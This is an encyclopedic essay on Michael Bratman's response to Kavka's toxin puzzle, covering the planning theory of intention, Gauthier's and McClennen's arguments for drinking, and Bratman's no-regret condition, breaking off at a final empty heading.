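# Michael Bratman's reply to Kavka's toxin puzzle and his account of the stability of intention

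## The toxin puzzle and the planning theory of intention

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to intend something and to act for a reason. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Gregory Kavka described a person who can gain a fortune just by intending to do something unpleasant, but who will have no reason to do it when the time comes. Philosophers have since used the case to test theories of what an intention is and how far a decision should govern what a person does later.

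The toxin puzzle challenges Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention more than it does most theories. On his theory, a decision about the future has authority over later conduct, so it can be reasonable to follow a plan that one would have dropped if one had reconsidered it. Yet Bratman denies that a rational person would drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999; first published 1998), he defended both this denial and the claim that a rational person can hold to a plan against temptation, and tied both to what the person would later regret. The two claims are hard to combine, for reasons that depend on the details of the puzzle and the theory.

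### Kavka's offer

An eccentric billionaire sets a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your bank account by ten the next morning, hours before you are supposed to drink the toxin, and you are then free to change your mind.

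The million dollars is harder to earn than it looks. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it after the scan, you do not intend to drink the toxin at all. At most, Kavka remarks, you intend to intend. You might instead resolve to drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of sickness. But you can already see tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will know whether the money is in your account, and that drinking the toxin will not change whether it is.

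The contract rules out the obvious remedy, which is to give yourself some other reason to drink. You may not promise someone who would hold you to it, sign an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you in that event. You also may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the relevant facts. You may still promise yourself that you will drink, but Kavka stipulates that you do not take pride in never releasing yourself from such promises. The record of earlier players also gives you no evidence that only those who drank got paid.

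One of the two lessons Kavka drew concerns what intentions are. If an intention were an inner performance or a command to oneself, you could intend to drink the toxin just by watching the clock and performing at midnight. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. Hence nobody can intend an act that she sees no reason to perform, or at least not when she has weighty reasons against it. He compares intention to belief. Wanting to believe something is not enough to make one believe it, because evidence constrains belief, and reasons for action constrain intention in much the same way.

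The other lesson is that reasons to intend can differ from reasons to act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. People judge an intention partly by the consequences of having it and partly by whether the intended act is rational. These standards usually agree, but here they conflict. Bratman calls the prize an autonomous benefit, meaning one that comes from having an intention and does not depend on carrying it out. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, collects everyday examples from the literature, including a person who settles a question now to get it off her mind and attend to something more pressing.

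Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, offers a deliberately bizarre counterexample to Kavka's claim about the nature of intentions. Ted is convinced that an evil genius will make him swallow any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, and that he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. He never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and he will have no reason to abandon an intention to drink, because he believes he will swallow the toxin either way. Ted therefore forms the intention to drink, collects the million and drinks, though he has no reason to drink. Mele thinks the rest of us cannot form this intention because we are convinced that we will not even try to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller accepts the example but attributes that conviction to the agent's belief that she will have no motive that could explain her drinking intentionally.

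Ted's case refutes the universal claim that every intention rests on a reason for the intended act, but it doesn't show how anyone else could get the money. An ordinary agent knows at midnight that she could avoid a day of sickness by abandoning her intention in the afternoon. If a theory of intention could show that a rational agent who had decided to drink would still be right to drink when the afternoon came, she could expect at midnight to drink, and the obstacle to forming the intention would disappear. Bratman's theory seems, on its face, to show this.

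### Why planning agents decide in advance

The planning theory dates from Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He restated and refined it five years later in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. Bratman starts from the future-directed intention, a settled commitment now to do something later. Other philosophers had started from intentional action and explained it by desires and beliefs. On their approach, when a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention consists in his desire to signal and his belief that raising his arm will do it, both standing in the right relation to the movement. Intentions for the future fit this approach badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. There is no action yet for a desire and belief to explain.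 One could still try to analyze her intention as desires and beliefs alone, but Bratman treats it as a distinct state of mind and tries to explain what it is by describing its function.

Bratman gives two reasons why it is useful to form intentions in advance instead of making each decision when the time comes. The first is that deliberation takes time and attention, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so it helps to do some of the thinking beforehand. The second is that people need to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times, and for that they must be able to predict what they will do. A planning agent, in his sense, meets these needs by settling on partial plans in advance, filling them in over time and acting on them. Not every creature that pursues goals is a planning agent, since an animal may act on its needs and its picture of the world without ever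 planning anything.

In Bratman's own example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it does not yet include a way of getting from the hotel to the airport, so he has to find one. He can't take the afternoon limo because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, but he could take a cab or a bus after the meeting. He weighs speed and convenience against cost in the ordinary way only when choosing between these remaining options.

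His plans must meet two demands of rationality. They must be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, which is why he cannot plan both to take the limo and to keep his appointment. He must also fill them in with adequate means by the time he needs those means. If he goes on intending to catch the flight but never settles how to reach the airport, he is guilty of what Bratman calls means-end incoherence. A prior plan therefore gives an agent problems to solve, which makes some options relevant, and the demand for consistency rules out others before the agent has weighed their merits. Most practical reasoning takes place within a framework of prior plans.

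### Stability as a default

None of this would work if the agent reopened every question whenever it crossed her mind. In *Le dilemme de Bratman*, a reconstruction of the 1987 book, Livingston (1993) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. An agent who cannot foresee the future and sticks rigidly to her plans will do many foolish things. But if she may drop a plan whenever she would do better without it, all the reasoning that counts happens at the moment of action, and the planning was a waste of time.

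Bratman takes a position between the two, based on the stability of intention, the degree to which a prior intention rationally resists reconsideration or abandonment. Someone who has decided to do something will normally not reconsider unless her relevant beliefs or desires change, and Bratman regards this disposition as part of what it is to have an intention. If she comes to believe that she cannot do the thing, she has to reconsider. Much other news should not make her reconsider, and some falls in between. Suppose she has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, on arriving, that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might well switch if she thought it over, but that would take time, and she may have arranged the rest of the evening around the play. If the gain from switching would not make up for the time and disruption of reconsidering, it is reasonable for her to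 go in, even though she would have chosen the concert had she been deciding from scratch.

People seldom calculate whether reconsidering an intention is worth the trouble, since the calculation itself takes time and effort, so they rely on habits. Bratman therefore assesses the habit by asking whether its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires passes some appropriate threshold. He counts the benefits of coordination as well as the time saved. People make plans with a friend who rarely cancels lunch, and a writer who knows she won't give up over every distraction has better reason to endure the early stages of a book.

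When an agent fails to reconsider out of a reasonable habit, her not reconsidering is reasonable too, and Bratman draws the consequences in order:

- If it was reasonable to form the intention, and reasonable since then not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to have the intention when the time for action comes.
- If it is reasonable to have it then, it is reasonable to carry it out.

Livingston reports two suggestions from the 1987 book about which habits of reconsideration pass the test. The first is that a reasonable agent tends to reconsider when she meets a problem *for* her plan, rather than one the plan leaves her to solve. A lecturer who wakes with a fever has a reason to reconsider giving the lecture, while one who hasn't decided whether to stand or sit only has a detail to settle. The second is that she tends to reconsider when the stakes are high and she has a good opportunity.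 Livingston doubts that this holds generally and gives a good counterexample. Sleep matters a great deal, and a person lying in bed has ample time to review her policy for getting to sleep, but reviewing it is likely to keep her awake.

### Why an intention is not a new reason

Bratman rejects the simpler view that an intention is itself a reason. On that view, an agent who had decided on the theatre would have another reason to go. He objects that this would permit bootstrapping, in which an agent gives herself a reason she previously lacked just by making up her mind.

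Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, traces the standard form of the objection to the 1987 book and quotes a later version of it. An agent judges that one goal has the better case, but decides on another out of weakness of will. If her intention gave her a further reason to take the means to the inferior goal, that reason might be enough to make those means the better-supported option, even though she judges the decision to be a mistake. Mele makes a related observation about ordinary speech. If someone asks him why he turned on his computer, he can reply that he intended to, but the questioner learns only that he didn't do it by accident. His reason was that he wanted to show his daughter how it worked.

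The same worry explains why Bratman considers how an agent formed her intention when he assesses what she does. Livingston recounts Bratman's example of a politician in a televised debate who has no time to rethink a prepared line of attack and sensibly carries it out. If the plan was irrational from the outset, sensibly not rethinking it cannot make it rational.

On Bratman's account, an intention provides a "framework reason", which affects what the agent may rationally decide by making some options relevant and excluding others. The force of this reason ultimately comes from how the whole practice of planning helps satisfy her rational desires. Intending to catch the Sunday flight, for example, does not add to the merits of flying that day.

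Smith thinks the objection proves less than philosophers suppose. Weak-willed intentions are products of defective agency, he argues, so they do not show that no intention is ever a reason. He also notes that Bratman later allowed that an intention can sometimes give a reason to take the means to what one intends. This matters for the toxin case because a decision to drink for a million dollars is not weak-willed, so an argument from weakness of will does not obviously apply to it. Still, it is hard to see how merely having decided to drink could give a reason strong enough to outweigh a day of painful illness.

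So the person deciding whether to drink the toxin should not argue that forming the intention gave her a reason to drink. The stability of intention offers a more promising argument. She had an excellent reason to form the intention, and she has learned nothing unexpected since midnight. She already knew that whether she got the money would be settled by the afternoon and that the toxin would make her ill. When nothing relevant has changed, the default is not to reconsider. If that default holds here, Bratman's own reasoning implies that it is reasonable for her to drink. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen also say she should drink, but on their own grounds.

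Bratman discussed the puzzle in his 1987 book, and in 1992 he concluded that a reasonable agent would reconsider in the afternoon and decide not to drink. When she deliberates again, she should consider only what will happen from then on, so she is choosing between a painless afternoon and a sick one. Part of his account of reasonable habits supports this conclusion, since the stakes are high and she has had all morning to think. But he judged habits by their long-run effects, and an agent who could count on herself not to reconsider in such a case would be a million dollars better off. He therefore needs to explain why a prior intention can make it reasonable to sit through a play that fresh deliberation would have rejected, but cannot make it reasonable to drink the toxin.

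## The argument for drinking and Bratman's rejection of it

Rudy-Hiller notes that Gauthier and McClennen are the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary person cannot win the money. Both hold that a rational agent can intend to drink the toxin, because she would be right to drink it when the time came. Gauthier reaches this conclusion by changing the theory of rational deliberation, whereas McClennen thinks Bratman's own theory already implies it.

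### Gauthier's two farmers

Gauthier's (1994) *Assure and Threaten* begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in two weeks, and you would both do better harvesting together than alone. She will help you if she expects you to help her in return. But once your crops are in, helping her would take work and bring you no benefit. You are selling the farm and retiring to Florida, so you need not worry about next year or your reputation, and you are indifferent to her. If your reasons for acting depend only on each act's consequences, you will have no reason to help. She can work this out too, so she leaves you to harvest alone.

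A sincere assurance would get you her help, and Gauthier supposes that nothing less would, because she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor deceiver. But you can't sincerely assure her that you will do something you expect to have sufficient reason not to do. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be best for you, and people sometimes do this, but nobody can choose it in advance as a single course of action, since someone who plans to break an assurance isn't sincere in giving it. The best course you can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier takes this to be your reason to help.

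One might reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here, just as a poor liar must go without what a good liar could get. Gauthier answers that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of talent does. A rational person can do whatever she would do if she had sufficient reason. If acting on her reasons leaves her worse off than she could have been, he suspects that the account of her reasons is mistaken.

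A subtler objector, who Gauthier says might be Derek Parfit, agrees that you would gain by convincing yourself that you ought to return the help, but thinks this belief would be false. A false belief can be useful, and in the same way a useful habit of deliberation can lead to irrational acts. Gauthier rejects the parallel. Beliefs have to meet a standard, truth, that does not depend on how anyone reasons, and he sees no reason to think that particular acts have to meet a similar one. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. For example, being disposed to return the help makes it possible to give the assurance. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when the agent knows that some other act would be better for her from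 then on.

Gauthier claims that his account keeps rational deliberation from defeating its own purpose, and that we should prefer an account that does this if we can find one. His argument depends on how well his account meets that standard, since he does not claim that the objector contradicts himself.

### When a commitment binds

Some commitments are foolish, and Gauthier needs a way to exclude them. He calls an act intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if she could have performed those acts while intending this one. Breaking an assurance is not compatible with having given it sincerely. He first proposes that rational agents perform only compatible acts. But suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. The proposal would require you to go to the meeting, even if your absence would hardly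 inconvenience the other person.

His second proposal excuses people too easily because it ignores commitments that were irrational to make. Suppose you offer $100 for something when you should have known that the owner would take $50. Your offer was irrational, so under this proposal you could rationally refuse to pay once you had the object. An owner who knew that you reasoned this way would be foolish to deal with you.

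In the test Gauthier settles on, the agent estimates how well her life will go if she takes the best action compatible with her commitment, and how well it would have gone had she never committed herself. If the first estimate is at least as high as the second, the commitment binds her. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish and she should do whatever is best from then on. So you may skip the meeting, but you must pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to you.

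The same test rules out most threats. Suppose you and your neighbour share the upkeep of a lane, and you threaten to let it fall into disrepair if she stops contributing. You would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If she stops contributing anyway, carrying out the threat leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so carrying it out fails the test. Since you can foresee this, you can't make the threat sincerely. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence, and he accepts that the test undermines that defence.

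### The toxin with numbers

To apply the test to the toxin puzzle, suppose for illustration that the agent values the money at 100 and the day of illness at −10.

| Course of action | Total value | Value from the afternoon on | Can she choose it as a plan at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, and drink | 90 | −10 | Yes, if it will be rational to drink |
| Intend to drink, then don't | 100 | 0 | No |
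| Never intend to drink | 0 | 0 | Yes |

She can't plan on the best result, 100, for the same reason that you can't plan to give a sincere assurance and break it. On Gauthier's test, she compares 90, the value of keeping the commitment, with 0, the value of never having made it. Since 90 is greater, the commitment binds and she should drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention and collect the money. If the illness counted as −110, drinking would leave her at −10, so the commitment would be foolish and she couldn't make it.

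Gauthier knows that many people will find this mad, so he offers a comparison. In it, you could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, set to release the toxin at the appointed hour, and the donor would accept this as proof of your intention. You would surely put up with a miserable night as well as a day's illness for a million dollars. Then it must be better still, he argues, to make up your mind to drink and spare yourself the night. An objector can agree that it would be excellent to make up your mind, if only you could, and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that a rational agent would then have to outwit her own rationality, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

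The couch example shows that it is worth paying a lot to ensure that you will drink. But someone strapped to a couch has no decision to make in the morning, so the example can't show that drinking is rational for someone who is still free to refuse. Gauthier needs a further premise to show that, namely that if it is beneficial to be disposed to do something, it is rational to do it. Bratman accepts something close to this for ordinary plans, since he thinks it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan when a beneficial habit leads one not to. McClennen bases his challenge on this.

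### McClennen's challenge

McClennen issued the challenge in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which Bratman quotes at length in his 1992 reply. In McClennen's slightly different version of the puzzle, the machine checks whether the agent intends to drink and whether she has the capacity to act on that plan. Bratman takes this to mean that she will not later reconsider and abandon the plan, so only someone who would drink gets paid.

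McClennen appeals to the value that Bratman places on coordinating with oneself at other times, and says that the toxin case poses this kind of coordination problem. Tonight it is in the agent's interest to plan to drink and to be able to carry out the plan, but tomorrow afternoon it will be in her interest not to drink. If she can coordinate her earlier and later selves, she gets a payoff of 90 instead of 0. A policy of not reconsidering in such cases therefore seems to pass Bratman's test for reasonable habits. McClennen calls a person who follows such a policy a resolute chooser, provided that her earlier and later selves can both reasonably expect to benefit from it. The later self benefits here because, although she is ill for a day, she has a million dollars.

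Bratman grants the point about coordination, so he needs a reason why the benefits of a habit should stop counting at this point.

### Smart's problem and the restricted theory

Bratman draws on an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the theory that we should judge rules by their consequences and particular acts by the rules. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian says that you should keep it, because the rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". If you accepted the rule only for its consequences, it is hard to see why you should follow it when you know that doing so will have worse consequences.

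Bratman's own theory also has two tiers, since it judges habits by their results and each failure to reconsider a plan by the habits behind it. He worries most about what he calls reflective agents, who want a justification for each act as well as for the habits behind it. Such an agent may have a habit of not reconsidering plans like her current one, but clearly see that she would gain by dropping it, even after allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering. If she keeps to the plan, she seems to be following the habit for its own sake.

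In 1987 Bratman had more or less assumed that any reasonable habit would contain an escape clause for obvious cases. By 1992 he no longer thinks he can rely on this. If only results matter, a habit with no escape clause might do better, and McClennen's toxin case looks like an example. So Bratman places the exception outside the habits. Whatever her habits are, an agent must reconsider when it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon the plan, just as she must when she learns that she can't carry it out. He makes an exception only if she has special reason to distrust her own judgment. His answer to McClennen then runs as follows:

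1. A beneficial habit can make it reasonable not to reconsider, but only in cases where the habit applies.
2. No such habit applies when it is obvious that abandoning the plan would be better, given the agent's reasons at the time.
3. On the afternoon it is obvious that not drinking is better, since it is worth 0 and drinking is worth −10.
4. The agent should therefore reconsider, and when she does, she should decide not to drink.

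Bratman calls this restricted theory View 4, the fourth of six views of how stable intentions should be. The view at one end of the list, which he finds in Donald Davidson, is that an intention is like an interim report on what seems best and has no stability apart from the reasons behind it. View 5, which Bratman attributes to McClennen, is View 4 without the restriction. Views 4 and 5 have the same implications for what the theatre-goer should do about her more expensive tickets. They differ only when sticking to the plan is obviously the worse option, which Bratman thinks is unusual when someone is writing a book or on her way to meet a friend for lunch.

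Bratman also conjectures that the unrestricted theory may suit the design of an artificial planner. The designers can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run. They do not face Smart's problem, because they are not trying to justify both the strategy and each act that follows from it.

### Is it habit worship?

The weak point in the 1992 reply is the second step. Bratman judges what is "obviously better" by the reasons the agent has on the afternoon, which concern only what will happen from then on. Gauthier and McClennen dispute that standard. Smart's promise-keeper is inconsistent because he believes that consequences are what count but follows the rule anyway. Gauthier's drinker ignores no such competing standard for single acts, because she thinks an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. McClennen denied that he had argued for View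 5. He thought that a different view of planning could also reduce Smart's problem, and that nothing in Bratman's account of plans ruled out adopting it.

This gets the drinker out of the contradiction, but she still needs to explain why she judges ways of deliberating by how they affect her life and doesn't judge this glass of toxin in the same way. She can say, correctly, that a person who judged it that way would never have got the million, but that is a fact about what kind of person it was useful to be at midnight. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, reports Howard Sobel's complaint that, on Gauthier's view, intentions seem to make acts rational by a kind of magic. Mintoff has more sympathy for the view, but he agrees that its defenders need to provide an explanation.

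One might instead defend the drinker on the ground that she knew at midnight that she would do better not to drink the next afternoon, and decided to drink anyway. On this defence, refusing to reopen the question need not be worship, because she has already considered it adequately and has learned nothing since. This does distinguish her from someone who clings to a rule in a situation it was never meant for. But at midnight she was deciding whether to be someone who intends to drink, with the million at stake. In the afternoon she has to decide whether to drink, which no longer affects whether she gets the money. If she had asked herself at midnight what to do once the money was settled, looking only at what would follow, she would have said that she should not drink. Gauthier will reply that she could not separate the two questions at midnight, because she could not choose the intention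 without also choosing the act. That is a fair point about midnight, but by the afternoon the questions are separate because the money is already settled.

### What is still up to her

In his 1998 paper, Bratman argues more directly for the forward-looking measure. His target is resolution, the view that an agent should carry out a plan that was best when she adopted it, provided she has received no unexpected information and her basic values haven't changed. McClennen's resolute choice is a view of this kind. Bratman objects that it leaves out the fact that agents are "temporally and causally located", a phrase Alberts quotes in *Bratman on Intending*. In the afternoon, the agent may well rank whole courses of action that include what she did at midnight. But, Bratman writes, "what is now under her control are her alternatives from now on".

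If the money is in her account, she can end up with 90 by drinking or 100 by not drinking. If it isn't, she can end up with −10 or 0. Either way, she is better off by 10 if she doesn't drink. Gauthier instead compares 90 with 0, which is what she would have had without the intention. If she has been paid, she can no longer get that result. Gauthier admits that the second outcome in his comparison need not be one the agent can still choose. He uses the comparison to decide whether the commitment binds her, and then has her choose among the acts that are still open. Bratman is best read as asking why a comparison with a lost alternative should determine whether she is bound.

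Gauthier himself gives some weight to where an agent stands in time. He used to hold that if it was rational to make a commitment, it was rational to carry it out, so long as circumstances had not turned out quite different from those the agent envisaged. He gave this up in 1994, because someone whose threat has failed now knows that making it was a mistake. The change creates a problem in a version of the harvest example that involves chance. If your neighbour helps you and you help her back, you get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If she doesn't help, you get 5. The expected value of exchanging help is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so it looks worth assuring her that you will return her help. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word leaves you with 0 when you would have had 5 without her help, so Gauthier's test releases you. Your neighbour can foresee this. She gets 10 if you return her help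 and 0 if you don't, so helping you has an expected value of 8 for her, while not helping gives her 9. She therefore declines, and you get 5.

Gauthier's remedy has agents adopt general policies and compare keeping a commitment with never having had the policy. Gains on some occasions can then make up for losses on others. But he concedes that a rational agent will sometimes be unable to make a commitment that would benefit her, such as a threat that would bring disaster on her if it failed. This weakens his case for drinking, because he objected to the orthodox view for sometimes making rationality an obstacle to the agent's own aim, and his view also does this, though less often.

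Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, replies to Bratman's objection from the agent's place in time. He says Bratman simply assumes that rational agents maximize the payoffs still to come rather than the payoffs of the whole course of action. To show how implausible this can be, he imagines the billionaire offering a million dollars for intending to hand back one dollar after the money arrives. On Bratman's view, a rational agent could not form even this intention, which Fumagalli considers absurd enough to refute the view. Mintoff borrows a similar example from Sobel, in which someone gives you a nickel now if you intend to hand him the red pencil in five minutes, and it seems easy to earn the nickel.

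Bratman can explain why these cases seem easy without agreeing that it is rational to drink the toxin. Handing over a pencil is so little trouble that it isn't worth reconsidering, and his restriction applies only when the gain from dropping a plan obviously outweighs the trouble of reconsidering it. The same may be true of handing over a dollar. Fumagalli tries to block this answer by requiring the sum to be large enough to matter to the agent, and he suggests a thousand or ten thousand dollars if one is too few. With those sums, Bratman has to say that the agent should keep the money, and therefore that she can't form the intention that would make her rich. This is uncomfortable in the same way as his original conclusion about the toxin. Once she has the million, handing back ten thousand dollars gains her nothing, however good the bargain looked the night before.

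The objection from the agent's place in time may rule out more than Bratman wants. Someone who resolved to stop after one drink but now prefers a second also controls only what she does from now on. If that were enough to settle what she should do, she should have the second drink, but Bratman thinks she can rationally refuse it.

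## The no-regret condition and the difference between toxin and temptation

Bratman gives the example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner and loves good beer with dinner, but can't concentrate on a book after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book to more beer and no book. Once she has drunk her first Pilsner Urquell, she prefers a second beer to the book, and after dinner she prefers the book again. This happens every evening, and she knows in advance that it will. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes the case at length, including Bratman's remark that Ann does not experience the new preference as compulsive. She can therefore refuse the second beer, and the question is whether refusing would be rational when she would rather drink it.

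Ann's situation resembles the toxin case. Looking ahead, she and the toxin agent would each do best to settle on a plan. Each knows that she will rank another option higher when the time comes, and neither will learn anything unexpected in between. Yet Bratman thinks that Ann should keep to her plan and that the toxin agent should not drink. To explain the difference, he starts from two principles about planning, each plausible on its own.

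### The linking principle and the standard view

Under the linking principle, a rational agent does not settle on a plan to act later if she expects that, in the circumstances she is planning for, she would rationally not do it. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, reproduces Bratman's full wording, which restricts the principle in three ways. It applies only to intentions that the agent forms by deliberating, so it does not cover one that a hypnotist implants. It applies only if she expects to have rational control over whether she acts, which she would not have if she were strapped to Gauthier's couch. It also applies only to the circumstances she planned for. Alberts mentions Bratman's example of someone who prepares for a job interview with Jones and finds Smith there instead. She can change her approach without violating the principle.

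The principle is about what the agent thinks it would be rational to do, which may differ from what she predicts she will do. Someone who decides to give up smoking may fear that she will weaken, but the principle does not count against her decision as long as she thinks that weakening would be a mistake. Mele's Ted also satisfies it, since he sees no reason to abandon his intention to drink. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor draws a similar principle from Kavka's puzzle, that it is irrational to intend to do what you know it will be irrational to do. He uses it to answer an argument in the theory of knowledge that someone who knows something can rationally intend to disregard future evidence against it.

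On the standard view, what is instrumentally rational for an agent depends on her evaluative ranking of her options at the time of action. Instrumental rationality here is relative to her own values, plans and concerns. Ann can't settle the matter by arguing that reading is a nobler pastime than drinking, because the standard view takes her ranking as given.

Together the two principles yield the strategy Bratman calls sophistication. On the standard view, it is rational to do what one ranks highest at the time of action. By the linking principle, one can't rationally plan to do something if one expects that it will be rational to do something else when the time comes. A sophisticated agent therefore plans only what she expects to rank highest when she acts.

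Sophistication gives Bratman the result he wants about the toxin. The agent knows at midnight that in the afternoon she will rank not drinking the toxin higher, so she can't settle on drinking it. But sophistication also implies that Ann can't settle on stopping at one beer, because she knows that after the first she will rank a second above her book. She could change her later ranking by making a bet that she would lose if she had the second beer. But she can't simply decide to have one beer and then carry out her decision, which is what people ordinarily take willpower to be.

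Resolution keeps the linking principle and drops the standard view, so rationality still requires the agent to follow a plan that was best at the outset if nothing relevant has changed. Ann can now plan on one beer, because she expects that stopping at one will be rational even when she would rather not. The toxin agent can plan to drink for the same reason, and she gets the million. But rationality then requires her to drink the toxin, a conclusion that Gauthier and McClennen draw and Bratman rejects.

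In Bratman's view, each strategy therefore gets one case right and the other wrong. Both strategies include the linking principle, so they differ over the standard view. Bratman needs to reject the standard view in a way that lets Ann refuse the beer without requiring anyone to drink the toxin.

### Why not just exclude autonomous benefits?

One difference between the cases is that Ann gets her evening of reading only if she carries out her plan, whereas the toxin agent's prize is an autonomous benefit, which doesn't depend on her drinking. This suggests that a rational agent carries out a good plan unless its benefit is autonomous, but that rule may not be a complete account.

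Autonomous benefits do cause special trouble for theories of choice. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, Van Hees and Roy (2007) try to add intentions to decision theory. In the standard model, an agent moves through a branching tree of choices and chance events, with a payoff at the end of each path. An intention is just a plan for which branches to take, and it affects the payoffs only through the choices themselves. The model therefore cannot represent a million dollars that depends on what the agent intends. Van Hees and Roy extend it to include such payoffs, and they conclude that the heart of the toxin puzzle is a tension between the demand that an agent's actions be consistent with her intentions and the demand that she maximize her payoff.

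Simply exempting autonomous benefits would remove this tension without justifying the exemption, and it would leave Ann's case unexplained. At dinner, she knows that her plan's benefit, being able to read, depends on stopping at one beer, but she now cares less about reading than about the second beer. Anyone who thinks she should refuse it has to explain why her ranking at that moment doesn't determine what she should do.

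### Looking back from plan's end

Bratman's explanation appeals to how Ann will look back on her choice. His no-regret condition has two parts, and he sets it out as an argument that an agent can use at the time of action:

1. If I stick with my plan, I will be glad at plan's end that I did.
2. If I abandon my plan, I will wish at plan's end that I had stuck with it.
3. So, other things being equal, I should stick with it, even though I now prefer to abandon it.

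To see how this works for Ann, suppose that she values her two possible evenings as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Before dinner | After the first beer | After dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beer and the book | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| More beer and no book | 7 | 8 | 7 |

After the first beer, she ranks having a second above stopping, by 8 to 6, so on the standard view she should have it. But she knows that her ranking will soon reverse. If she refuses the beer, she will be reading an hour later and will be glad she refused. If she drinks it, she won't be able to follow her book and will wish she hadn't. Both premises are true, so she should stop at one unless there is some other reason not to. She can see this before dinner, so the linking principle no longer prevents her from planning on one beer.

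The argument's premises concern only Ann's attitude at plan's end. If the argument instead summed her preferences over the whole evening, a strong enough craving at dinner could outweigh her preferences before and after. A very strong craving might still count among the "other things" that have to be equal.

Because of that qualification, expecting to regret abandoning a plan does not always mean that one should keep it. Bratman's 2005 paper *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* mentions that an agent's reason to keep a plan would be undercut if she distrusted the way she formed it. If Ann had settled on one beer while ill and gloomy, for example, she might have good reason to reconsider.

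The argument also has to specify the time from which the agent looks back. Two minutes into her second beer, Ann would probably be delighted with her choice. Asking how she will feel in thirty years would not help either, since she is unlikely to remember the evening. Bratman picks out plan's end, a later point that the plan itself fixes. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) explains that a plan to resist temptation often extends beyond the moment of temptation to the agent's later reflections on whether she followed through. Ann planned to read that evening, so the relevant time is after dinner. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, describes plan's end as the point after which the agent will not change her attitude to what she did.

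### The toxin agent looks back

Suppose the toxin agent has somehow formed the intention and the million is in her account. With the values used earlier, she will end up with 90 if she drinks and 100 if she doesn't, so in the afternoon she prefers not to drink. A week later, when any illness has passed, she will still think that not drinking was the better choice. Both premises of the argument for sticking with the plan are therefore false, because she will regret having spent a day in pain for nothing if she drank, and she will not wish she had drunk if she didn't.

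The two agents differ in whether the preference that opposes the plan will last. Ann's preference for a second beer goes away, and when she looks back she agrees with her earlier self. The toxin agent keeps her preference for staying well, and later she still agrees with the judgment she made in the afternoon.

Hinchman illustrates the difference by changing one detail of Kavka's offer. In the changed version, the billionaire pays for drinking the toxin instead of for intending to drink it. The agent might still hesitate with the vial in her hand, but she could steady herself by remembering that she won't regret drinking. The toxin and the illness are the same, but this is now an ordinary temptation case, and she can form the intention without difficulty.

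| Plan | Expected attitude after following through | Expected attitude after not following through |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: stop at one beer | Glad | Regret |
| Toxin, with payment for intending: drink | Regret | No regret |
| Toxin, with payment for drinking: drink | Glad | Regret |

Autonomous benefits, which do not depend on carrying out the plan, matter to Bratman's verdict, but he does not need a separate rule about them because the no-regret condition already covers them. An agent who carries out the plan for such a benefit bears a burden and gains nothing by it, and she can foresee that she will regret doing so.

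The regret that matters concerns the toxin agent's decision in the afternoon, when she knew it was already settled whether she would get the money. Bratman specifies in 2017 that she should assess that decision in light of what she believed about the facts when she made it. A defender of resolution may object that she will be glad she drank, since she is a million dollars richer, but that is not an assessment of the afternoon decision on those terms. The restriction likewise excludes regret due to bad luck. If Ann refuses the beer and her book turns out to be dull, she may wish she had ordered another, but she couldn't have known at dinner that the book would be dull.

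A convinced follower of Gauthier might not regret drinking, because she thinks it was rational. To meet the second part of the condition, she would also have to regret it if she didn't drink, which means being sorry that she had kept both her money and her health. She might regret having broken a resolution, but Kavka stipulates that the agent takes no pride in keeping promises to herself. If she is sorry only because she thinks it was irrational not to drink, her regret depends on the theory in dispute and can't be used to support it.

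### Why she doesn't get the money

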